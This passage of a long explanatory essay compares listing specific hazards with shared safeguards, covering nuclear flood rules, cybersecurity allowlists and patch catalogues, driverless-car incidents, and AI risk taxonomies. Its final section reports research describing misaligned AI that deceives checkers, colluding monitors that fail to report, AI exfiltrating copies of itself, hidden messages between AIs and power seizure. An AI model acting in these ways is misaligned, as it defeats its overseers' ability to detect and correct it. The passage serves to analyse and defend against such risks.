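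The plant-by-plant process did lead to some protection. According to NEI, most sites showed that even extremely rare floods would not reach their key safety equipment, and the others improved their barriers or plans. This is compatible with the two-thirds figure, because a higher flood estimate matters less if the key equipment is above that level. NEI also says that all sites had to show they could still use FLEX in a severe flood, and that the NRC eventually decided no operating plant needed further regulatory action on earthquakes. NEI represents the companies involved, so its account is likely to favour them.

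The dissenters still had the better engineering argument. FLEX is needed when a flood exceeds the plant's design, but a storage building that meets only the design level is likely to flood too. The plants' assessments may have solved this for now, but a one-time assessment is weaker than a permanent requirement. Section 50.155 lets a plant change its arrangements without asking the NRC if they still comply with the section. The section would therefore allow a plant to later move its pumps to a building that would survive only the old flood estimate.

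The commissioners also removed detailed requirements for drills, staffing and communications, and for combining the new guidelines with the existing emergency procedures. They kept a general duty to train the people who would use the equipment. Baran considered drills essential because the equipment helps only if crews can use it.

Cost may explain some of the disagreement, but the sums were small compared with the $4 billion the industry had already spent. Exchange Monitor reports that the draft would have cost $1.7 million per site and the final version about $110,000. The NRC's industry-wide estimate of $7.2 million implies about 65 sites, so the two versions differ by roughly $100 million, or 2.5 per cent of the $4 billion. These estimates exclude the equipment itself, which the plants had already bought under the 2012 order.

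### The 2026 proposal to sort events by frequency

The 2019 dispute was about how large a flood or earthquake plants should prepare for. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a more general way to decide which events its safety assessments should cover. President Trump had ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".

The regulations have never contained a general definition of a design-basis event. Engineers have traditionally worked from a standard list of accidents in the NRC's guidance for reviewing safety reports. In the proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC explains that this approach worked for large reactors like those now operating but may not suit new designs. The concern is reasonable, because an accident that matters in a water-cooled reactor may be impossible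 in one cooled by something else, which will have its own possible accidents.

The NRC would replace the list with two thresholds for how often an initiating event, meaning the event that starts an accident, is likely to happen. The definitions contain no figures, which the NRC leaves to separate guidance. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting, outlines how engineers would treat each category:

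| Estimated frequency of the initiating event | Category | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the higher threshold | Design-basis event | Traditional cautious analysis |
| Between the two thresholds | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic analysis, assuming that equipment works unless the event disables it |
| Below the lower threshold, the "threshold for credibility" | None | No regulatory treatment, unless a regulation requires it |

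For events in the middle category, engineers would also have to look for cliff-edge effects, in which a slightly worse event has a much worse result. For example, a flood wall protects a building's generators until the water rises just above it, when the water may reach all of them.

The definitions would apply to new applications, starting 180 days after the final rule took effect. Existing plants could choose to adopt them. The change is part of a proposal of just over 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described the proposal as removing "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", and the agency expects it to save up to $1.86 billion.

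The public could comment until 31 August, and the NRC planned to publish the final rule in December 2026. The rule was not yet final on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, about using test data from government reactor projects, was the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the president's order.

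### Events without a frequency

Sorting accidents by frequency helps engineers avoid spending their limited time on one that might happen once in a billion years while neglecting one that might happen once in a thousand. Two thresholds also give them a consistent way to treat designs that the old list did not fit.

But analysts can compare an event with the credibility threshold only if they have thought of it and estimated its frequency. An event that nobody has listed gets no treatment, just like one below the threshold. Analysts have at least some evidence that an event below the threshold is rare, but they have no such evidence for an event they missed, which might happen every twenty years.

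The standard list of accidents has the same gap, but cautious analysis can partly fill it by chance. If engineers assume the worst about a listed event, they may install a larger pump than that event requires, and the spare capacity may help with an event that nobody analysed. The NRC wants to reduce unnecessary caution in the analysis of rarer events, which would save money but could also remove some of this unplanned protection.

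Even for listed events, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose engineers believe a certain flood has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. Over 60 years of operation, the chance of at least one such flood is about 0.6 per cent. If better data show that the true figure is 1 in 500, the chance over 60 years is about 11 per cent. New information can change flood estimates a great deal, as it did at Palisades. If a revised estimate crossed a threshold, it would change how carefully engineers had to analyse the flood.

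The result also depends on how analysts group events. If the threshold for credibility were 1 in a million per year, 200 separate events that each had a 1 in 2 million chance per year would all fall below it. Their combined chance, though, would be about 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the threshold, so they would easily exceed it if analysts grouped them because they all led to a loss of power. The NRC's draft guidance covers how to group events as well as how to estimate their frequency, and the grouping guidance will greatly affect which events count as credible.

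The proposal would keep one protection against these problems by retaining events that a regulation specifically requires plants to consider, however rare. The NRC gives the loss of all AC power as an example. The FLEX requirement would probably remain for the same reason, so plants would still have to prepare for a loss of power without first estimating how likely each possible cause was.

The portable equipment would be less secure. Section 50.155 requires it to be protected only against natural hazards as large as those in the design basis, and the NRC already uses frequency thresholds to help choose the design levels for wind, floods and earthquakes. If the designers of a new plant underestimate how often large floods occur, they may set the design flood too low for both the plant and the building that stores its portable pumps.

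## Which approach holds up when the system or its attackers keep changing?

A nuclear plant changes slowly, and a flood doesn't adapt to the plant's defences. But companies update the software in computer networks and driverless cars every few weeks, and people who attack networks change their methods once they learn what a defence blocks. A list of known dangers can therefore be out of date soon after somebody finishes it. Shared mitigations also protect against less as attackers find ways around them, so both approaches need continual maintenance.

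### Listing bad programs or good ones

Traditional antivirus software works from a list. The vendor collects malicious programs, extracts a recognisable pattern (a signature) from each, and sends the signatures to customers' computers, which block any file that matches. A new malicious program can get through until the vendor has seen it and sent an update.

The firewall designer Marcus Ranum thought it was hopeless to list threats one by one, which he called "enumerating badness" in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). A typical antivirus package then recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he argued that it would be much easier to list those and let nothing else run. Security engineers now call such a list an allowlist.

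Ranum regarded enumerating badness as one case of a wider mistake, "default permit", or allowing everything that nobody has forbidden. Early network managers did this when they blocked three risky kinds of incoming connection and let the rest through. The opposite policy, "default deny", blocks everything that nobody has approved. Ranum once persuaded a client with a banking website to list every correctly formed web address on the site and divert all other requests to a locked-down server. The client had wanted to divert only known attacks. Ranum's version would also divert new kinds of attack, unless they used a listed address.

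People will leave things off an allowlist, as they do with any list, but these omissions are easier to find than missing hazards. If a company forgets to approve its accounting software, somebody will soon complain, whereas a safety team may learn of a hazard it forgot only from an accident. The dangerous mistake with an allowlist is approving something harmful, which nobody is likely to complain about.

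Ranum expected managers to object that a large company could never know all the programs it relied on. He replied that a chief technology officer who had no idea what was running could not plan for growth or disasters either. That is a reasonable answer, but 30 programs on one expert's computer are a poor guide to the work involved in a hospital or university. In *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*, Miessler thought permitting only known good programs was a great idea but had "major issues" with the essay. Ranum did not think allowlists would solve everything.

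The work also depends on how the computer recognises an approved program. It can check a cryptographic hash, a sort of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This is strict, but somebody has to approve a new fingerprint after every update. The computer can instead accept anything with a particular publisher's digital signature. Updates then go through automatically, but the company is trusting everything the publisher signs. This second method becomes more tempting when the software changes often.

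### When an approved program does the damage

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. The company signed the update as usual, and around 18,000 customers installed it. An allowlist based on the publisher's signature would have let the update run.

Attackers can also do a lot of damage with programs already on the computer, such as PowerShell, which Windows administrators use to run commands. Security engineers call this "living off the land". The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that advises Australia's government on computer security, has changed its requirements because of it. According to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), one level of protection now requires agencies to review their allowlist rules every year and apply Microsoft's recommended blocklist, which names programs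 that attackers are known to misuse. That level previously required neither. Default deny therefore needed some enumerated badness to deal with dangerous programs among the approved ones.

This makes coverage less stable than it is for natural hazards. Suppose 90 per cent of attacks rely on an unapproved program and 10 per cent use only approved ones. An allowlist that works perfectly would stop 90 per cent of attacks. If half of the blocked attackers then learn to use approved programs, it will stop only 45 per cent, even though the allowlist has not changed. Not every attacker will have the skill or patience to switch, so the allowlist is still worth having, but a coverage figure from one year may not apply to the next.

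### How Australia arrived at 85 per cent

Australia's Defence Signals Directorate (DSD), since renamed, has published something close to a real coverage figure. In February 2010, it ranked 35 ways to prevent or limit intrusions into government networks. It based the ranking on incidents it had dealt with and its own tests of agencies' defences.

DSD's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2011) put four strategies at the top:

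1. Patch applications, meaning install the updates that fix security flaws in programs such as PDF readers.
2. Patch the operating system.
3. Give as few people as possible administrator accounts, which can change how a computer is set up.
4. Allow only approved programs to run.

DSD reported that together these would have prevented at least 70 per cent of the intrusions it responded to in 2009 and at least 85 per cent of those in 2010. In the next edition, *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2012), the allowlist rose from fourth place to first. Of the 35 strategies, antivirus software ranked 25th and blocking a list of known malicious websites ranked 34th. The agency also preferred a list of approved websites, because a blocklist would cover only "a tiny percentage of malicious domains".

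The agency arrived at the 85 per cent figure by looking back at the intrusions it had handled and judging which ones the four strategies would have stopped. It did not publish the number of cases or explain how it made the judgements. GovTechReview's *Three security habits could prevent 85% of hacks* (2012) reports that the agency's operations centre identified 1,260 incidents in 2011 and escalated 310 of them, but nothing connects either number to the percentage. The sample also leaves out intrusions that nobody detected, which were probably more sophisticated than average.

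The wording changed over time as well. DSD wrote that at least 85 per cent of intrusions in 2011 used "unsophisticated techniques" that the top four would have mitigated, a weaker claim than saying the four would have prevented the intrusions. ASD's later explanation, *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, applied the figure to intrusion techniques, which is a different quantity. If one of ten techniques accounts for half of all intrusions, a package that stops the other nine covers 90 per cent of techniques but only half of intrusions.

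Even so, the figures are better evidence than most. The agency published its first list in February 2010, so most of the intrusions from 2010 and 2011 came later, and the strategies still seemed to cover them. But the result supports a mixture of approaches, because two of the four strategies are patching, which fixes particular known flaws, while the other two work against flaws nobody has listed. For example, an attacker who breaks into a word processor through an unknown flaw may still be unable to start a new program, or to take over the whole computer from an ordinary user's account.

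### What the Australian guidance says now

The four strategies grew into the "Essential Eight" in 2017. ASD's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents* adds restrictions on macros (small programs inside Office documents), the removal of risky features from browsers and other software, a second proof of identity at login, and regular backups. Much like the containment wall at the invented fuel depot, backups limit the damage from a failure rather than prevent it. An organisation can use them to restore its data after ransomware, a disk failure or somebody's mistake, provided the same event has not destroyed them.

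ASD dropped the numbered ranking because some readers misinterpreted it, and sorted the strategies by what they achieve, such as preventing malicious software from running, limiting an intrusion or recovering data. It suggested a different order for implementing them against each of several threats, including ransomware and employees who steal data. So the document groups by mitigation but uses a short list of threats to set priorities. ASD rates signature-based antivirus as "limited" and warns that no set of strategies is certain to prevent every incident.

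ASD found that only 22 per cent of Australian government bodies had reached the second of three levels of protection in all eight strategies in 2025, up from 15 per cent the year before. Because a body's overall level is that of its weakest strategy, many of the bodies that fell short still had most of the protections in place. The figure had been 25 per cent in 2023, before the agency tightened its requirements. For example, some bodies had been counting security questions as a second proof of identity, which the new requirements did not allow.

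Critics had complained for years that the requirements for each Essential Eight level kept changing, so organisations seemed to be getting worse when their security had not changed. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, Chris Horlyck, ASD's head of cyber security resilience, agreed that this had happened, because ASD kept fitting responses to new attack methods into the existing levels. He also said the Essential Eight dated from a time when organisations mostly ran their own computers. Much of its advice does not transfer well to cloud services, where the provider controls the machines.

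On 15 October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) launched the ASD Essentials to replace the Essential Eight, which remains available during the transition. The new framework has separate chapters for office IT, industrial control systems and the cloud. It describes the outcomes an organisation should achieve and gives it more freedom to choose how to achieve them. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that organisations group their assets by similar risk and rate each group separately. Many of the recommended actions also refer to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of known attack techniques. ASD has therefore moved away from a fixed set of safeguards while tying its advice more closely to a list of attacks.

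An outcome such as "only trusted software runs" should still apply after a move to the cloud better than an instruction about Windows settings would, but it is harder to check. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that the question used to be whether an organisation had ticked the box and was now whether its security worked. He thought the new question was better but worried about who would answer it. The government's scheme has just over 400 registered assessors, who mostly work for government and large companies.

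### A list of flaws that attackers are using

Ranum also criticised "penetrate and patch", which means finding flaws in software and fixing them one at a time. He argued that if this worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of flaws by 2005. He wanted companies to design software securely from the start. But organisations have to use the software that exists, and researchers now publish tens of thousands of flaws a year. Few organisations can fix them all promptly, so they need some way to choose which to fix first.

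The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a catalogue for this purpose in November 2021, under its *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*. A flaw qualifies if it has an identification number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear way to fix or avoid it. By default, the directive gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with a newly listed flaw, or six months if its number dated from before 2021. CISA justified the catalogue with research showing that attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of all known flaws.

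An invented example shows how much such a list can help. A company has 1,000 unpatched flaws, attackers will use 40 of them, and the staff have time to fix 100. If they choose at random, they will fix about 4 of the 40. If a catalogue names 30 of the 40, which no general safeguard could do, they can fix those first, choose the other 70 at random, and fix about 31 of the 40 in total.

There is some evidence that organisations use the catalogue. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by Bitsight, a company that rates security from the outside, covered more than a million organisations. They fixed half of the catalogued flaws within 174 days, but took 621 days to fix half of the other flaws. They still missed CISA's deadlines for about 60 per cent of the catalogued flaws, though federal agencies, which must follow the directive, were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations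 to meet them. CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed catalogued flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the catalogue's effect. Flaws that attackers are using tend to be serious and well publicised, so organisations would have fixed many of them quickly anyway. The difference between federal agencies and everyone else is stronger evidence, although agencies may differ from companies in other ways. None of the figures show how many break-ins the catalogue prevented.

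The catalogue also has a built-in delay, because a flaw can't be added until somebody has been attacked through it. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public on 9 December 2021, shows what lists and general safeguards each contribute. It was in Log4j, a free component that thousands of products used to record events. An attacker sent a server a line of specially written text. When Log4j recorded the text, it contacted the attacker's computer, fetched a program and ran it.

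Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging tool, which hardly anyone had thought of as a way in. The usual attack needed the server to make an outgoing connection, so allowing servers to contact only approved addresses would have blocked it even before anyone knew about the flaw. DSD had ranked a similar restriction for office computers ninth among its mitigation strategies in 2012. But the restriction did not remove the flaw, and attackers found variants that relied less on outside connections. CISA could list Log4Shell in its catalogue only after the flaw was discovered, but it did so within a day or so, and agencies then knew what to fix first.

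### Faster attacks with familiar methods

So far, AI has mainly made familiar attacks quicker, rather than inventing new kinds that existing safeguards do not cover. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers combined cheap AI models with automated hacking tools originally written to test defences. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those the agency had seen.

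This is encouraging for shared mitigations. A second proof of identity stops an attacker with a stolen password whether a person or an AI agent types it in. But "nearly all", like Australia's 85 per cent, is a judgement about only the attacks that somebody noticed, and it covers only a few months. On 1 December the agency published another article, whose title refers to "a major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability", and warned that progress in AI models changed the risk for every organisation.

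Speed causes more trouble for lists. Suppose attackers once took 20 days to start using a newly published flaw and a company took 14 to patch it, leaving a six-day margin. If AI shortens the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 12, even though the flaw is on its list and it patches as fast as before. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credited AI with also helping defenders find and fix flaws faster.

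As the list of flaws grows, a catalogue of the most urgent ones becomes more useful. It also becomes more important to have safeguards that work before patches are applied, such as dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others.

### Unknown scenarios on the road

Makers of driverless cars have to deal with an enormous variety of events on the road, and every software update can change how the car responds to them. This differs from dealing with attackers because pedestrians are not usually trying to defeat the software.

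The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers accidents in which nothing has broken but the design was not good enough for the situation. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes on a dry road, and the software responds correctly | Low sun blinds the camera, and the developers know it |
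| **Unknown** | Something odd happens that nobody considered, and the car copes | Something odd happens that nobody considered, and the car does not cope |

Developers want to minimize both unsafe areas. They start with the known scenarios by describing where and when the car is meant to drive, listing the conditions that might mislead it, and testing how it behaves. If the risk is too high, they can improve the software, add another sensor or stop the car from driving in those conditions. The scenario then moves into the known and safe area.

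Developers have to search for unsafe scenarios they don't yet know about. They drive long distances, vary the weather and traffic at random in simulations, and study near misses from cars already in service. Once they find an unsafe scenario, they can work on it. A list is particularly useful at this stage because developers can run every scenario they have found against each new version of the software, which can reveal whether an update has brought back a failure they had already fixed.

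The search takes a very long time if the failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the US, who were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at a steady rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

For 95 per cent confidence, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Developers will have changed the software many times by then, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

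How the remaining danger is distributed also matters. Suppose unknown scenarios cause one serious failure per million miles. If there are ten such scenarios, each happening once in 10 million miles, the developers can find and fix them one by one and soon make the system much safer. If there are 100,000, each happening once in 100 billion miles, fixing one hardly helps, because the next failure will almost certainly come from a different scenario. A general safeguard is worth much more in this second case, which the engineer Philip Koopman has called the "heavy tail" problem.

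Developers already use something like default deny. They approve certain streets, speeds and weather, and the car is not supposed to drive outside them. As a shared mitigation for anything the software can't handle, the car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe. But a computer can usually refuse to run an unknown program without hurting anyone, whereas a car that meets an unknown situation is already on the road, where both stopping and moving can be dangerous.

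### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

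A January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise's directors, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after side impacts. It had also lost track of the woman, although her feet and lower legs were still visible to one camera. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

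Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions. A car that stays in the lane may cause another crash or block a fire engine, and San Francisco's fire department had already complained about driverless cars getting in its way. But pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not establish that before moving. The software could also keep the car where it was after some collisions, so the right response was available, but a wrong diagnosis prevented it, much as at Three Mile Island.

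Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed how they responded after a crash. In its recall notice, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5 and 39 per cent, so ordinary driving could easily have failed to reveal the problem.

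A longer list might have helped here. Someone who asked what could be under or beside the car after each type of collision could have thought of a trapped pedestrian, and the developers could have tested for it. A stricter fallback might have helped even without the list. For example, the car could have stayed still after any collision with a person, or any collision it could not classify confidently, until someone had checked. That rule would have left more cars waiting in traffic.

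### Waymo in the power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many driverless cars wait for people at once. A fire at a substation contributed to the outage, which affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

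Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the incident, explains that the company's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many did so at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road.

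Waymo's account does not give the number of remote workers or the length of the delays, but arithmetic shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose there are 30 workers and each takes a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. If 20 requests arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute and reaches 300 after ten minutes. A car that joins then will wait ten minutes, even if every worker does the job perfectly.

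Remote help covers a very wide range of situations, because a person can make sense of ones that no programmer listed. It works as long as the cars need help at different times. The power cut was a common-cause failure, so cars everywhere needed help at once. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, even if repeated a thousand times. To find the problem, the testers would have needed a scenario that included the whole fleet and the people supporting it.

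Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and was now adapting them to the fleet's current size. The safeguard had become less adequate because the fleet had grown, even though no new hazard had appeared on the road. The company also began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This addresses a specific failure that is now on the list, and it should leave more remote workers free for other problems. It will not help if an earthquake, a wildfire or a faulty software update makes hundreds of cars ask for help, unless Waymo also limits how many requests can arrive at once or gives the cars something safe to do while they wait.

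## How do AI developers and regulators organise AI risks?

AI developers usually list the harms that worry them most, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and decide in advance how capable a model must be in each area before they add safeguards. The EU also names specific risks. Google DeepMind has its own list, but in 2025 its researchers also published a broader scheme that groups risks by mitigation. New models can often do things that earlier ones could not, so any release may bring a danger that no one has listed.

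### Google DeepMind's four areas

The broader scheme comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The scheme covers only severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. The researchers favour handling lesser risks by releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. That would be too late for severe harm, so they want to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of danger.

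They sort risks by whatever changes the developer's response, above all by who intends the harm, if anyone does. This gives four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure. The developer tries to keep dangerous abilities away from such people by training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, restricting access and protecting the model from theft.
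- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give an answer that stands up to human checking, knowing that the answer is wrong. The developer tries to train the model to pursue the intended goals. In case that fails, the developer also monitors the model and limits its access, as if it were an employee who might be untrustworthy.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising that it will. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The remedies are more capable models, gradual release, automatic checks on the AI's actions, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme.
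- Structural risks: harm arises from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. For example, one company's caution may achieve little if its competitors race ahead. The remedies are often new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create.

An example shows how this differs from sorting by type of harm. Suppose a city loses power in four ways. A saboteur uses an AI model to break into the grid's controls. An AI that runs the grid cuts the power on purpose. The same AI overloads a weak line by accident. Thousands of household AI assistants all switch on the heating at once, when electricity is cheapest. A list of domains might put all four under "critical infrastructure", but closing the saboteur's account would not prevent the outage caused by the household assistants.

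However, a device that disconnects an overloaded line would protect it in the last two cases, and perhaps in all four. Like the float cut-off at the invented fuel depot, it responds to the effect rather than the cause. Shah and colleagues sort mainly by intent, which is a kind of cause. Their areas therefore group risks by mitigation only to the extent that the intent behind a harm determines which safeguard would stop it.

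### Where the grouping is incomplete

Shah and colleagues call the risk areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They suggest using the safeguards from both areas when this happens, but do not settle whether some combinations need their own safeguards.

If an unanticipated failure falls into two areas, the overlap does little harm because either set of safeguards might stop it. Gaps between areas are more dangerous. The definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistakes all refer to harm that the developer did not intend, so none of them covers a company that deliberately builds an AI to seize power. A mistake also has to come from a short sequence of outputs, so damage that an AI agent unwittingly did over months of work would not fit neatly into any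 of the four areas.

Two of the areas get little attention. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but thousands of copies of one AI model may make the same mistake at once, while people usually make different ones. A mild version of this happened when driverless cars all requested help during San Francisco's power cut.

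They also set aside structural risks, which they describe as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs "a bespoke approach". By the scheme's own standard, these risks hardly form a group, because they share no mitigation. Their common feature is that an AI developer can't do much about them alone. Knowing this is useful, but it leaves governments and others to work through the risks one by one.

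The plan for misuse also depends on a list. It works roughly like this:

1. Experts describe realistic ways in which somebody could cause severe harm with an AI model. This is called threat modelling.
2. They work out which abilities the model would need, and set a threshold for each.
3. They test the model against the thresholds.
4. If it reaches one, the developer adds safeguards and has a separate team try to break them.

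If nobody thinks of a kind of misuse in the first step, it has no threshold or test. The model may still have safeguards because it reached another threshold, but they may not work against that misuse. If the model reached no threshold, the plan does not require any safeguards.

The plan for misalignment depends less on a list. A developer who treats the AI as a possibly untrustworthy employee can limit which files it may open without knowing why it might try to open them. But the developer may use other AI models as monitors, and Shah and colleagues warn that these could also be misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they see. That would be a common-cause failure, because misalignment would affect both the AI and its monitors.

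### Why surprises depend on gradual progress

Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as the computing power and research behind them grow fairly gradually. If AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human workers, they think it very likely that developers would fail to foresee some major problem. With smaller steps, developers can test their safeguards on each new model and find mistaken assumptions before the consequences are severe. They can also postpone work on dangers that only a far more capable AI could pose.

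For example, suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a clumsy form at level 6 on some scale of capability and becomes a serious threat at level 8. A developer whose models go from level 5 to 6, 7 and then 8 will have two chances to notice the clumsy version and prepare. If its models instead jump from level 5 to level 8, the developer won't see the ability until it is already a serious threat.

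The assumption is about the size of the steps, not their speed. If AI does much of the research that improves AI, all three steps might take three weeks. The developer would still get two warnings but would have only days to act on each. Shah and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that AI may have to take over more of the safety work for people to keep up.

Gradual progress and Wildavsky's advice to learn from small mistakes also help only with dangers that have a mild form. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it was tested would give little warning, however gradually its abilities grew.

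Other developers make similar assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, used the company's experience with its model Claude Opus 4.5 as partial evidence that the model's successor was safe. Anthropic thought the two models were similar enough to rule out a dramatic change in capability.

A bigger step came in April with Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) describes "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases". The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. This does not refute the assumption, which allows for uneven progress, and Anthropic noticed the change before releasing the model. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting employees use the model widely.

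Developers also need to measure the steps. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If every new model gets full marks on a test, the test can't show whether the latest one is slightly or far better. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities as models grow among the limitations of its case on misalignment.

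### Are misuse and misalignment really different?

Richard Ngo, a researcher then known for his work at OpenAI, thought misuse and misalignment were not different enough to be useful as separate categories. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he called a provocation, Ngo (2024) argued that the distinction made sense when AI was a tool. As AI models become agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, misusing one increasingly means telling it to do something harmful, and what happens next is much the same as if the AI had started it.

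Ngo argues on technical grounds that the two problems need much of the same work. Monitoring users' requests and monitoring the AI's actions require similar systems. Detecting an AI that behaves well until it decides to misbehave is like detecting one that somebody has secretly trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. An AI sending another AI a hidden message that makes it do something bad is similar to jailbreaking, in which a person finds words that get a model past its safety training.

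His second argument is that the right policy on misuse depends heavily on who the misuser is. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download looks dangerous if the worry is terrorists building biological weapons. It might even help if the worry is governments building them, since governments will have such models anyway and everyone else could use them for defence. Misalignment varies in the same way, because a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one in use throughout a major army.

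Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. It might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. He thinks that, for most purposes, defenders don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants let operators respond to a failure before they know its cause. The same reasoning applies to AI. If an AI agent starts copying a company's customer records to an outside server, a monitor can stop the copying even if nobody knows whether an employee ordered it. This helps considerably with unforeseen failures, whose cause may stay unclear for some time. Shah and colleagues partly follow this approach in practice, since they recommend monitoring and access limits for both misuse and misalignment.

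But the company still has to act after the copying stops. If an employee gave the order, it can close the employee's account. If the AI acted on its own, closing the account won't help, because the AI may do the same thing with the next employee. The company needs to retrain or withdraw the AI instead. Prevention also differs, because checking users' identities doesn't make a misaligned AI safer, and an obedient AI doesn't protect against a malicious user. If the company knows whether to distrust the employee or the AI, it also knows whether it can rely on the same AI to help investigate.

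Ngo's category is also narrower in one respect, since a fraudster who wants money, or an AI that fakes its test results to get a better score, may not be trying to seize power. He admitted he had no clear classification of coalitions, though he suggested ordering them by size, from small groups to large powers. He disagrees with Shah and colleagues less than it first appears, because both want to sort risks by what changes the response. But Ngo thinks the size and position of the people and AIs involved often matter more than who had the idea.

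### When a better-aligned AI is easier to misuse

A safeguard for one area can also increase the risk in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider a more powerful kind of AGI, superior to humans in virtually every intellectual ability. If it is misaligned, it may try to take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI will do what the people in charge of it want, and they may want to dominate everyone else. They can use the AGI to do this only if it reliably follows their instructions, so preventing misalignment makes this kind of misuse possible.

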